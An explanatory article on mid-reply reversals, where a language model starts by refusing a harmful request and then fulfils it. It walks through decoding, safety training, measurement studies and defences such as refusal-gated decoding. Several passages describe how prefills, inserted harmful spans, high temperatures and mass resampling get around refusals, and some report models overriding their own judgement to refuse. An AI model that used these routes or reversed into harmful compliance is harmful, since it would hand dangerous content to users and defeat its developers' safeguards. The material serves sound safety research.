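# Why language models reverse course partway through a safe answer

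## What a mid-reply reversal is and how a model writes a reply

In a mid-reply reversal, a language model starts a reply by refusing a harmful request, then fulfils the request in the same reply. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train them to refuse requests for things like weapon instructions or harassing messages, and a reply that starts as a refusal usually ends as one.

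*XSTest* (2023), a set of prompts that Röttger and colleagues wrote to catch needless refusals, includes a question about good ways of killing time at the airport. Meta's Llama 2 replied that it could not suggest harmful or illegal activities, then wrote "However" and listed some ways to pass the time. The refusal was a mistake, probably triggered by the word "killing", and the list was harmless. In a mid-reply reversal, the model refuses, pivots and answers in the same way, but the request is dangerous.

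A language model can reverse course partway through a reply because it produces the reply in small pieces, calculating each one anew from the text so far. The reversal requires neither a change of mind nor an insincere refusal, though it would look like one of these in a person.

### Writing one token at a time

The pieces are tokens: words, or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the network takes in everything written so far, including the user's request, and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, use the product rule (also called the chain rule) to get from these steps to the probability of a whole text. For a request x and a reply of n tokens, it reads:

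P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

As a made-up example, suppose a model assigns "I" a probability of 0.90 as the first token, "cannot" 0.95 after "I", and "help" 0.99 after "I cannot". The probability that the reply opens with "I cannot help" is then 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.85. The rule does not require later tokens to be consistent with earlier ones. Earlier tokens affect later probabilities only through what the network has learned about how such text tends to continue. A reply that refuses for three sentences and then complies therefore also has some probability, though usually a very small one.

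A separate procedure, called decoding, turns the probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so the same input gives the same reply every time. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The network first computes a raw score for each token, its logit z. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities, after dividing each of them by the temperature T:

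pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A high temperature (T) shrinks the differences between logits and makes the probabilities more even, while a low temperature enlarges the differences. Suppose the only two possible tokens are one that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer, and the refusal token's logit is higher by 5. The answering token then has a 0.67% chance at T = 1, 7.6% at T = 2, and about 0.005% at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which makes some continuations impossible at that step.

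Greedy decoding removes the randomness, but it does not rule out a reversal. If a word like "However" becomes the most probable next token partway through a refusal, greedy decoding will choose it on every run. The airport reply is an example, since Röttger and colleagues ran all their models at a temperature of zero.

The chosen token is added to the end of the text, and the next step starts from the longer text. In ordinary decoding, as *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) puts it, "there is no taking back tokens that have been generated". An unlucky draw at token 40 therefore stays in the input for every later token. The opening refusal stays in the input too and makes further refusal more likely, but it has this effect only as text, because no separate record of a decision to refuse binds the later steps.

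The exceptions are all additions to the ordinary procedure. Some systems draft a few tokens ahead with a small, fast model and discard those the main model rejects before they enter the reply. Zhang and colleagues trained models to produce a special reset token. When it appears, the surrounding software shows the user only the new reply that follows. In a later method, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model's output specifies how many of the preceding tokens to delete.

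### How a text predictor learns to refuse

The first and longest stage of training produces a base model, which only predicts text. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B correctly supplied George W. Bush, then continued with other officeholders, an executive order, a gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answered the question in two sentences and stopped.

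Supervised fine-tuning accounts for much of the change from a model that continues text to one that answers requests. Developers collect example requests with good replies and train the model to predict those replies token by token, with the same objective as before. Training minimises the sum, over the reply's tokens, of −log P(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁), where x is the request and yᵢ is the reply's i-th token. The loss excludes the request's tokens, so the model learns to write replies rather than imitate users. To teach refusal, developers include harmful requests paired with refusals. During this training, the model predicts each token from the example's own correct text, but in use it continues from what it has just written. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

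Preference training works on whole replies. People, or another model, compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one. In the classic version, a second network, the reward model, learns to give each reply a single score r by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Applying σ to the difference in scores gives the estimated probability that a judge would prefer one reply to the other, so a 2-point lead corresponds to 88%. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, drops the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. Lambert describes supervised fine-tuning as a per-token update, whereas preference training adjusts the model at the level of the response and also shows it what to avoid. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models,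 describes base training followed by supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and then further reinforcement learning.

The refusals this process produces can be very uniform. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, reports that 72% of the 144 refusals GPT-4o gave without explanation were identical. Newer models vary their wording more and tend to give reasons. The stock openings matter because safety training can concentrate on them. When it changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of a reply, Qi and colleagues call the result shallow safety alignment.

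A chat system wraps each message in special markers that show whose turn it is, and the model starts writing after the marker that opens its own turn. Software can put text there before the model begins, and the model has to continue from this text, which is called a prefill. Nothing in the token sequence distinguishes the tokens the model produced from those someone else supplied, so the model treats a prefilled opening as the start of its own reply. Researchers use prefills to study what a model does from a chosen starting point, and attackers use them to get past the refusal.

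### What counts as a reversal

For *WildGuard*, a tool for moderating model output, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) gave their human raters a category called "refusal then compliance", for replies that first refuse an instruction and then answer it anyway. The raters had to mark such replies as *not* refusals. Röttger and colleagues had earlier classed them as "partial refusal", along with every other mixture of refusing and answering, and *ALTSTEER* (2026), a study of steering models towards safer replies, still uses that scheme. A reversal can therefore count as compliance in one study and partial refusal in another, which makes published rates hard to compare.

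The definition here is narrower than either label. A reversal requires a harmful request, a refusal that the model wrote itself, and later text in the same reply that fulfils the request. A grader finding no refusal is not enough. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) used the WildGuard tool to judge refusal and harm separately. A reply without a refusal did not necessarily comply, and the harmful label also covered replies that only began to comply or merely repeated the request. A warning followed by an answer, which Rao and colleagues call "disclaimer compliance", is not a reversal because it contains no refusal. A reply that answers some parts of a request and declines others is not a reversal either, because the model can do both without contradicting itself.

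Four other things are easy to confuse with a reversal.

**Variation between samples.** With sampling switched on, a model may refuse a question in one reply and answer it in another. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, took prompts that seven models refused under greedy decoding and drew ten replies to each at a temperature of 2. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of those prompts got at least one coherent reply that did not refuse. These replies differ from one another, but each may be consistent from start to finish, so the result is not evidence of mid-reply reversals.

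**Harmful text from someone else.** A model that continues a harmful prefill did not produce the harmful opening. This is harder to see when the inserted text comes later in the reply. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) inserted short harmful spans at random points inside refusals and let the models continue. The finished text can look exactly like a spontaneous reversal, in which a model starts to refuse, then pivots and complies. But the experimenters supplied the pivot, so the result is evidence about what a model does after harmful text appears, not about how often it would have written that text unaided.

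Many good refusals go on to offer a **safe alternative**. *Refusal Steering* (2025) gives the example of a request for a convincing lie to tell a boss about missed work. The reply declines and offers to help write an honest explanation. It has the same surface structure as a reversal, including the "instead" or "however" in the middle, so a search for pivot words alone cannot identify reversals. A reply is a reversal only if its second half delivers what the first half declined. Some cases are doubtful, such as when the "alternative" is a lightly disguised version of the original request, and a judge has to read the content to decide.

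**Changes between turns.** A model may refuse one message and comply with the next. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports an experiment in which nine models refused a large request and then received a smaller version of it. The requests were for negative opinions about kinds of institution, which are far from the most harmful content a model could produce. Claude Opus 5 complied with the smaller request in 29.3% of trials when it was asked on its own, and in 65.8% after refusing the larger one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. In every such case, a new user message with a changed request comes between the refusal and the answer, whereas in a mid-reply reversal the only new input is the model's own text.

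Some models reason before they answer, and the reversal sometimes happens in that reasoning. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in reasoning traces, has a category for traces in which the model recognises that it should refuse and then overrides that judgement. If the reply that follows complies from the start, it does not contain a mid-reply reversal.

### Entry, persistence and recovery

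Three separate things must go wrong for a refusal to end as a harmful reply: harmful text must appear in a reply that had been safe (entry), it must continue (persistence), and the model must fail to return to safe text (recovery). An unlikely token or a misplaced "however" might explain entry, but not why the next two hundred tokens are also harmful. Lyu and colleagues attribute this persistence to "autoregressive consistency", the tendency of a next-token predictor to continue in the direction its reply has already taken. Remedies also target different stages. Zhang and colleagues observe that standard safety training aims to make harmful replies less likely in the first place, and they built their reset token for cases where that prevention has failed.

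An example with invented numbers shows why the division matters. Suppose a refusal runs to 200 tokens and each token has a 0.1% chance of entry. The chance of getting through all 200 safely is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, so harmful text enters about 18% of replies. If the model recovers in 90% of those, about 1.8% of all replies stay harmful to the end. Qi and colleagues quote a Llama 2 refusal of 325 tokens. At that length, the same risk per token would raise the share of replies with harmful text to about 28%.

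A second invented model has a 0.01% chance of entry per token and no ability to recover. Over 200 tokens, about 2% of its replies end up harmful. A tester who counted only final outcomes could hardly tell it from the first model. A tester who placed harmful text in both models' replies would see the first turn back nine times in ten and the second never turn back.

The word "recovery" in this example also leaves out the harmful text the model writes before it turns back. Suppose the first model has a 5% chance of turning back after each harmful token. It then needs about 45 tokens to reach a 90% recovery rate, and it writes 20 harmful tokens on average before it turns back. The user will have read those tokens by then unless something deletes them first.

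The example's weakest assumption is that the chance of harmful text entering is constant. A refusal's first words are nearly fixed in some models, and a pivot is probably more likely at the start of a new sentence than in the middle of a word. The chance also differs between requests. If one request in ten had a 1% chance per token and the rest had none, the average would still be 0.1%, but harmful text would enter only about 9% of replies instead of 18%. Researchers can test the assumption with repeated sampling and measurements at successive points in real replies.

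## How often models open with a refusal and then answer

No published study appears to have counted true reversals in replies that nobody has tampered with, or recorded how far into a reply they begin. At least one recent model, GPT-5 mini, often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers, but nearly all the known cases involve requests that were not clearly harmful. For harmful requests, existing studies give only rough limits on how often this happens.

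### Refusal phrases and judged outcomes

The clearest figures are a by-product of Jordan's door-in-the-face study. To find requests that models refuse, Jordan pooled 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and sent each one to six models in August 2026, with no earlier conversation. Two language models from other companies judged every reply, and a reply counted as a refusal only if both judges called it one. Jordan also searched the start of each reply for stock refusal phrases, which takes much less computation.

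The phrase test, which looks for listed refusal phrases, overcounted refusals for GPT-5 mini and undercounted them for Claude Opus 5. It put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while the judges put it at 20.9%, because the model often starts with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, the test found 7.0% and the judges 11.5%, because Opus 5 words its refusals more conversationally. At least 250 of Opus 5's 790 written refusals must have contained none of the listed phrases.

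GPT-5 mini's gap of 12 points is roughly 900 prompts. This is the number of replies that matched a phrase without being refusals, minus an unknown number of real refusals that matched no phrase. At least 900 replies therefore had a misleading opening. Not all of them are full answers, because the judges could also label a reply as partial or as a request for clarification, and a reply on which they disagreed did not count as a refusal.

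Very few of the 900 mismatches can involve harmful prompts. The test sets' makers labelled 5,914 prompts benign, 1,149 controversial and 601 harmful. Many of the benign prompts only look dangerous. Both judges classed between 91.8% and 97.4% of GPT-5 mini's replies to the harmful prompts as refusals, depending on the test set, which leaves about 27 replies. Even if all 27 opened with a refusal phrase, they would make up only 3% of the mismatches.

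Based on the same 27 replies, GPT-5 mini reversed course on at most about 4.5% of the harmful prompts. That limit holds only if the judges classified the replies correctly. A human reader checked 100 replies chosen to be hard to classify and disagreed with the judges' shared verdict on eight. In seven of those, the judges had labeled the reply a refusal and the human considered it compliance.

A refusal phrase before a harmless answer may just be clumsy wording. In an example from Jordan's instructions to the judges, a user requests a fictional character's passport number. A reply explaining that the character has no passport counts as compliance, but it could easily begin with "I can't provide that".

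Phrase lists also go out of date. Jordan's matching method dates from 2023, when models apologised far more. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. Researchers still use such lists. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat people who defend computer systems, counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any listed phrase. The list includes warnings about possible misuse, so a complete answer with such a warning would count as a refusal, as would a true reversal.

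*SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of how models handle unsafe instructions, uses the opposite rule. A reply that starts by refusing still counts as fulfilment if it goes on to give substantial help. Its researchers labelled 7,040 replies by hand and used a held-out portion to test how well automatic methods matched the human labels. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0% at chance level and 100% for a perfect match. Keyword matching scored 37.3%, and GPT-4o acting as a judge scored 78.9%.

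### Replies to harmful requests

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* tested 16 models on the same 200 harmful prompts, 132 from *SORRY-Bench* and 68 from real conversations with chatbots. Of the 3,200 replies, 17% complied fully and 4% partially. Safety filters blocked another 2%, and the remaining 77% did not comply. Compliance ranged from 8% for the smallest Llama model to 38% for a Qwen model with reasoning switched on.

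These labels are based on what a reply provides, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then provide the content anyway. Any reversals are therefore among the 21% of replies that complied. Their number can't be determined from the data, because the researchers analysed refusal wording only in replies that did not comply. Most of the complying replies may contain no refusal.

The study does show how often a refusal leads into something harmless. In 39% of refusals, the model went on to supply a safer alternative, such as general guidance or support resources. (The automatic judge was less reliable on this label than on most, matching the human one 83% of the time.)

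The closest thing to a count of reversals comes from an older study, *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which put 939 risky questions to six models. Three annotators gave each of the 5,634 replies two labels. One recorded whether the reply was harmful, and the other recorded what the model did, such as declining, disputing the question's premise or following the instruction. The two labels conflicted in 26 replies, all from the small open models ChatGLM2 and Vicuna. Thirteen of these followed the instruction harmlessly, and the other 13 were harmful despite a label such as "cannot assist". Those 13 are 0.7% of the two models' replies and about 9% of their harmful replies.

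The true number of reversals could be lower than 13, because some of these replies criticised the request without refusing it, and the labels do not show whether the criticism came before or after the harmful part. It could also be higher, because each reply got only one label for what the model did. If an annotator labelled a reversal "followed the instruction", there would be no clash and the reply would not be counted. Wang and colleagues concluded that future annotation should allow several labels per reply.

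The rate may be different under deliberate attack. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that in 31% of successful attacks on a Qwen model, the model first refused and then completed the task.

### Disagreement over partial refusals

Annotators struggle to consistently apply a category for mixed replies. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models protect some groups of people more than others. They wrote 800 templates for demeaning requests and filled them in with 41 groups, such as Taoists and Canadians. Their label "partial refusal" covers any reply that fulfils the request but adds a disclaimer, an ethical comment or some element of refusal.

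Two graduate students independently labelled 500 of the replies. They agreed on 97.21% of refusals and 78.57% of compliant replies, but on only 48.57% of partial refusals. Their overall agreement was as high as 95.80% only because 86% of the sample were plain refusals. It is hard to decide what counts as an element of refusal. One published example of a partial refusal is an essay arguing against giving Canadians important jobs in technology firms, with a note that its arguments lack empirical evidence. Readers could disagree about whether that note shows reluctance or is part of the essay.

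Even with better agreement, this category would not be a count of reversals, because it includes answers that only add a disclaimer. It probably also misses some reversals. Khorramrouz and Levy first used a keyword filter to remove obvious refusals, about 72% of all replies, and this filter would also have removed replies that began with a stock refusal and then complied.

The meaning of "partial compliance" varies just as much. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a partially compliant reply delivers a recognisable part of what the user wanted. Two people coding 100 replies agreed perfectly on whether compliance was full, partial or absent. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, uses the term for replies that give general information nobody could act on and contain no refusal phrase, so its definition excludes reversals.

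### Refusals from outside the model

Sometimes a refusal comes from a classifier or filter instead of the model. Jordan distinguishes three layers of refusal. A separate classifier run by the provider can stop a request before or during generation, the model can write a refusal itself, or a filter can block the finished reply. Jordan told them apart by the status codes that providers return with each reply.

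The provider's classifier stopped 794 of the 7,664 prompts for Opus 5, while the model refused 790 in its own words. Of the 794 blocked prompts, 517 were labelled benign. GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 such blocks, while Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had none. A single refusal rate for Opus 5 would therefore combine classifier blocks and the model's own refusals in nearly equal numbers, although only the model can reverse course in the middle of a sentence.

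A provider's filter can also change the apparent order of events. *Handle streaming refusals*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, explains that a refusal written by the model arrives as ordinary text, whereas a classifier's intervention comes with a special stop code. In its sample, the classifier stops the reply after some text has already appeared. If a researcher saved only that text and a refusal notice, the model would seem to have started to answer and then refused. A filter could also hide a reversal by cutting off the reply just after the model changed course. Anthropic advises developers to send refused requests to another of its models, so an answer that follows a refusal may come from a different model.

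Dropping the blocked replies can also bias the results. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the classifier stopped 34.6% of the prompts sent to Opus 5. If those were the most dangerous prompts, the remaining replies don't reliably show how the model would respond without the classifier.

### What labels within a reply would show

Suppose a model writes three replies to the same harmful request. The first complies from the start and ends by advising against the plan. The second refuses for two sentences and then complies. The third refuses, gives two harmful sentences, and then refuses again. A judge could reasonably label all three "partial compliance", although the first contains no reversal and only the third contains a recovery.

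Labelling each sentence as refusal, harmful or neither would separate them, and labelling each token would also locate the point of entry. With enough replies that open with a refusal, researchers could then calculate the risk of entry at each position t:

h(t) = (replies whose first harmful token is at position t) / (replies that reach position t with no earlier harmful token)

If h(t) stayed flat, the earlier worked example would be about right to assume a constant risk per token. A peak after the opening sentence would suggest that refusals tend to fail once the stock phrase ends. The same labels would also show how long harmful passages last and how often the model returns to a safe answer.

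The closest existing dataset is FineHarm, built to train a filter that reads replies as they appear (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025, *From Judgment to Interference*). It includes 12,677 harmful replies to harmful prompts, and a language model labelled every sentence. Only 46.0% of the sentences in those replies are harmful, and harmful words are spread roughly evenly throughout. This suggests that harmful replies don't usually begin with a long refusal, since that would make harmful words scarce near the start.

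However, FineHarm is weak evidence about reversals. Li and colleagues generated many of the harmful replies with an "uncensored" model, which would seldom refuse. They also gave refusals and neutral remarks the same benign label. The word labels don't show exactly where harmful content begins, because a simple rule marked every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful.

A study measuring reversals would also have to be large. If researchers examine n independent refusals and find no reversals, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. One refusal without a reversal for each of Jordan's 601 harmful prompts would therefore rule out only rates above 0.5%. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 refusals. The easiest way to collect that many is to draw many replies to each prompt, but the risk can differ between requests, so those replies are not independent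 evidence about harmful requests in general.

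## What temperature and repeated sampling do to refusals

Researchers have found that a higher temperature makes a model's refusals less consistent, and that sampling more replies raises the chance that at least one is not a refusal. But most of the non-refusals they found seem to have diverged from refusals within the first few tokens, so they are weak evidence about reversals partway through a reply.

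### A two-token example

Suppose a model can start its reply with only two tokens, one that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer. At a temperature of 1, the refusal token has a 99% chance, or odds of 99 to 1. Sampling at temperature T divides the logits by T, which raises these odds to the power 1/T. At T = 2, the odds are √99, or about 9.95 to 1, and the refusal token's chance falls to about 91%.

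The gap widens over repeated draws. The chance that at least one of ten independent replies opens with the answering token is:

T = 1: 1 − 0.9900¹⁰ ≈ 10%

T = 2: 1 − 0.9087¹⁰ ≈ 62%

Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, and the effect of temperature depends heavily on how the remaining 1% is divided among them. If 100 tokens shared it equally, the refusing token's chance at T = 2 would be about 50% instead of 91%, because a higher temperature raises the chances of all 100 unlikely tokens. Discarding the least likely tokens before sampling raises the refusing token's chance.

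The example also treats the first token as deciding whether the model refuses. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) gives this some support. In Llama 3.1 8B's replies to questions about hazardous knowledge, the token "I" opened the large majority of refusals and almost none of the compliant answers. But a reply that starts differently can still be a refusal. Howard and colleagues sampled Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 2 on harmful prompts that it normally refuses in stock wording. Within four tokens, 24% of the samples no longer matched any known refusal opening, yet the model still refused about 93% of the time on the same test set.

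Finally, the example gives every request the same 99%. Real requests differ enormously, and this matters most when someone draws many replies.

### How often real models change their answer

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled each of the 70,080 replies as refusing, partial or complying.

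Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of a prompt's 20 replies that got the most common label for that prompt. For example, a prompt with 17 refusals and three partial replies scores 0.85. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one label, which takes only one reply that differs from the other 19. Between 6.7% and 12.0% of prompts scored below 0.8, Larsen's threshold for calling a prompt unstable.

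Replies to the same prompt got different labels more often as the temperature rose. For Llama 3.1 8B, the five replies to a prompt got more than one label for 5.1% of prompts at T = 0 and 23.6% at T = 1. The average across the four models rose from 7.8% to 19.4%.

Some of Larsen's other findings complicate the idea that raising the temperature weakens refusals. Compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%, so the models became less consistent without becoming more compliant. Larsen suggests that some high-temperature replies were too incoherent to count as help. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran four attacks against five models. Raising the target model's temperature from 0 to 1 changed the attack success rate by up to 18 percentage points, sometimes upwards and sometimes downwards. Their test set had only ten prompts, though, so one changed outcome could move a result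 by 10 points.

Much of the instability comes from prompts that ask for copyrighted text. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found 112 of these. Of them, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of the prompts about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. The models may have had no clear rule about quoting song lyrics or book passages, which is a different problem from wavering over whether to help with a weapon. The exact share due to copyright is uncertain. The copyright, hacking and misinformation prompts would together give about 132 unstable prompts, but Larsen's overall rates imply at most 125 for any one model. Either some prompts fall into two categories or the figures come from different calculations.

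Some label changes come from the judge. Greedy decoding should give the same reply every time, but small rounding differences in the hardware can alter the text. Qwen 2.5 produced five identical greedy replies for only 154 prompts (17.6%). Claude, the judge, gave conflicting labels to the identical replies for nine of those prompts, so at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes at T = 0 came from the judge. The same check on Llama found one conflict in 643 prompts. Monteuuis and colleagues saw much larger effects from a judge's randomness. When an attack counted as successful only if the judge called it harmful ten times in a row, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 cut one measured success rate from 86% to 32%.

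Labeling partial replies separately also inflates the share of prompts that change label. When Larsen merged them with refusals, the average share fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The lower figure is more relevant to safety because it leaves out prompts where the model only moved between a plain refusal and a hedged one.

### Refusal-gated decoding

In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2024), Huang and colleagues showed that changing decoding settings such as temperature was enough to disrupt the safety training of the open models of the time. Howard and colleagues measured the effect on seven newer models and designed refusal-gated decoding to prevent it.

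The researchers used 2,650 prompts: 1,300 that a model should refuse and 1,350 that it should answer. Each model first replied by greedy decoding, and three judge models decided by majority vote whether the reply was a refusal. The researchers then sampled ten replies to each prompt at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2. Their main measure, greedy-refusal preservation, is the share of prompts refused under greedy decoding for which a sampled reply is still a coherent refusal.

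At T = 2, ordinary sampling preserved 91.9% of greedy refusals on average. The lowest rate was 84.0%, for Qwen3.8-27B on WildJailbreak, a large set of harmful and benign prompts. With ten samples per prompt at T = 2, 14.5% to 38.2% of greedily refused prompts produced at least one coherent non-refusal. At T = 1, the range was already 3.2% to 17.2%, so for some models much of the inconsistency is present at an ordinary temperature.

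Raising the temperature changed how Qwen2.5-7B refused much more than whether it refused. On harmful prompts that the model had refused under greedy decoding, the share of replies that opened with a stock refusal fell from 72.5% at T = 1 to 47.3% at T = 2, while coherent non-refusals rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. The rest of the change was mostly refusals with less standard wording, such as a lecture on why the request is unethical. A test based on stock phrases would have wrongly shown a large drop in safety.

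The method works in four steps:

1. The model writes a trial reply by greedy decoding.
2. Software compares the trial with a list of known refusal openings. The trial is compatible if it could still grow into a listed opening (as "I" could) or already starts with a complete one (such as "I cannot help").
3. If the trial becomes incompatible, the software discards it, and the model samples a new reply from the original prompt at the high temperature.
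4. If the trial ends, or reaches 128 tokens, while it is still compatible, the user receives the trial itself.

The list combines standard phrases with openings learned separately for each model. Howard and colleagues kept a learned opening only if at least 98% of the training replies that began with it were refusals. Most ordinary answers fail the comparison almost immediately, so the trial adds an average of only one to three tokens to them and lengthens the typical wait by 2.2% to 4.3%. In a faster variant, a small classifier reads the model's internal state before the first token and skips the trial when its confidence is high.

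Refusal-gated decoding raised preservation at T = 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of refused prompts that got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten replies fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%. Most of the remaining failures came from greedy refusals whose wording was not on the list.

The method preserves the mistakes of greedy decoding. It gives no protection on harmful prompts that the model answers under greedy decoding, and it repeats needless refusals that random sampling sometimes avoids. Depending on the model and test set, the share of benign prompts answered was 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points lower than under ordinary sampling.

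### Reversals the gate would let through

A greedy reply that opens with a refusal and later reverses could pass the gate. In the second step, a trial that starts with a listed opening, such as "I cannot help", is compatible no matter what the model writes afterwards. If the next sentence begins with "However" and goes on to provide the harmful content, the software still treats the trial as a refusal and returns it. Because the trial is greedy, the user would get roughly the same reversal on every attempt.

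The published results put a rough limit on how often this happened. The three judge models read each greedy reply in full, so they could label it a non-refusal even if it opened like a refusal. Based on the percentages for each model and test set, the gate returned about 7,900 greedy replies, of which the judges had labelled about 94 (1.2%) non-refusals.

True reversals are probably a small part of the 94, which also include harmless answers to benign prompts and judging errors. But the figure could miss some reversals, because replies stopped at 128 tokens and the judges leaned towards the label "refusal". When three of the researchers checked 50 replies by hand, their majority label differed from the judges' on five, all of which the judges had labelled refusals.

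Howard and colleagues looked for replies that opened with an offer of help and then declined, and found 31 among 8,512 refusals generated with greedy decoding. They did not count refusals that turned into answers.

### Different replies and changed replies

Larsen labelled whole replies, as did Howard and colleagues, so the label can change from one reply to another without any reply reversing course partway through. Larsen's labels also don't record the order of events within a reply, so a reply that did reverse course could be labelled either "partial" or "complying".

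The available data on openings suggest that most of the variation starts early. At T = 2, 43% of the Qwen2.5-7B samples departed from the greedy wording within four tokens. A model that departs this early has usually not yet refused, so there is no refusal to reverse. This fits evidence that safety training acts mainly on a reply's opening tokens.

Refusals usually survive high temperatures, which is also evidence against frequent reversals. The earlier worked example assumed a 0.1% risk of harmful text at each token. If a single pivot token carried that risk at T = 1, the two-token arithmetic would raise it to 3.1% at T = 2, and only about 2% of 128-token refusals would avoid a pivot. Ordinary sampling preserved 91.9% of refusals. Many refusals are much shorter than 128 tokens, and discarding unlikely tokens makes some pivots impossible, but the gap is too large for the assumed 0.1% risk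 to be realistic for most refusals.

Reasoning models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can hold the reasoning fixed and resample only the final reply. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, did this with four open models and 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. They generated five reasoning traces for each prompt and five replies for each trace. They scored every reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance), then compared the spread of scores across all replies to a prompt with the spread among replies that shared a trace.

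Holding the trace fixed removed much of the variation in all four models. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation among replies with the same trace was 0.003. One fully compliant reply and four refusals would give a standard deviation of 0.4, so fewer than one trace in 100 can have produced that mixture. Random reversals in this model's final replies must therefore be rare, at least at the temperature of 0.6 that the researchers used. The standard deviation would not reveal a reversal that occurred in all five replies.

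Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for the point in the reasoning where the outcome was settled. They chose prompts where different traces had led to different outcomes, cut the traces off after each sentence, and let the model write the rest ten times. In a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 continuations each. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually.

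Researchers could use the same technique to measure reversals directly. They would keep the first sentence of a model's own refusal, sample many continuations at each temperature, and count how many go on to comply. Because the first sentence is fixed, temperature could affect only the text after it.

### Risk over many samples

If each reply to a request has the same independent probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply among K is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a 1% risk per reply becomes a risk of about 60% over 90 replies.

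Repeated sampling was also tested on Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 50 harmful requests with no attack wording. With one reply per request, all three measures gave a success rate of 0%. With 100 replies per request at a temperature of 0.8, a judge model found at least one harmful reply for half the requests, and one researcher's informal reading put the share at about 42%. A search for replies without stock refusal phrases found at least one for every request, partly because it also counted incoherent text.

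In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, again without attack wording, to five models and drew 10,000 replies to each request at T = 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
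| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judging errors add up over so many replies. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 would find "harm" in 63% of requests whose replies were all safe. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge made such errors less often, at least on Olmo's refusals, so Llama 3.1 8B's 74.0% is unlikely to be mostly judging errors. The probability of harm also often shifted by several orders of magnitude when another model paraphrased the requests with no attempt at an attack. For Qwen2.5 7B, one request went from 0.02% to 45%.

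The formula with a single p is misleading when requests differ this much. Howard and colleagues' data show the error on a small scale. At T = 2, 6.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's replies to the harmful prompts it had refused under greedy decoding were coherent non-refusals. If each of those prompts had carried the same risk, 47% of them would have had at least one non-refusal among ten replies. Only 25.1% did, because the failures were concentrated in a minority of the prompts.

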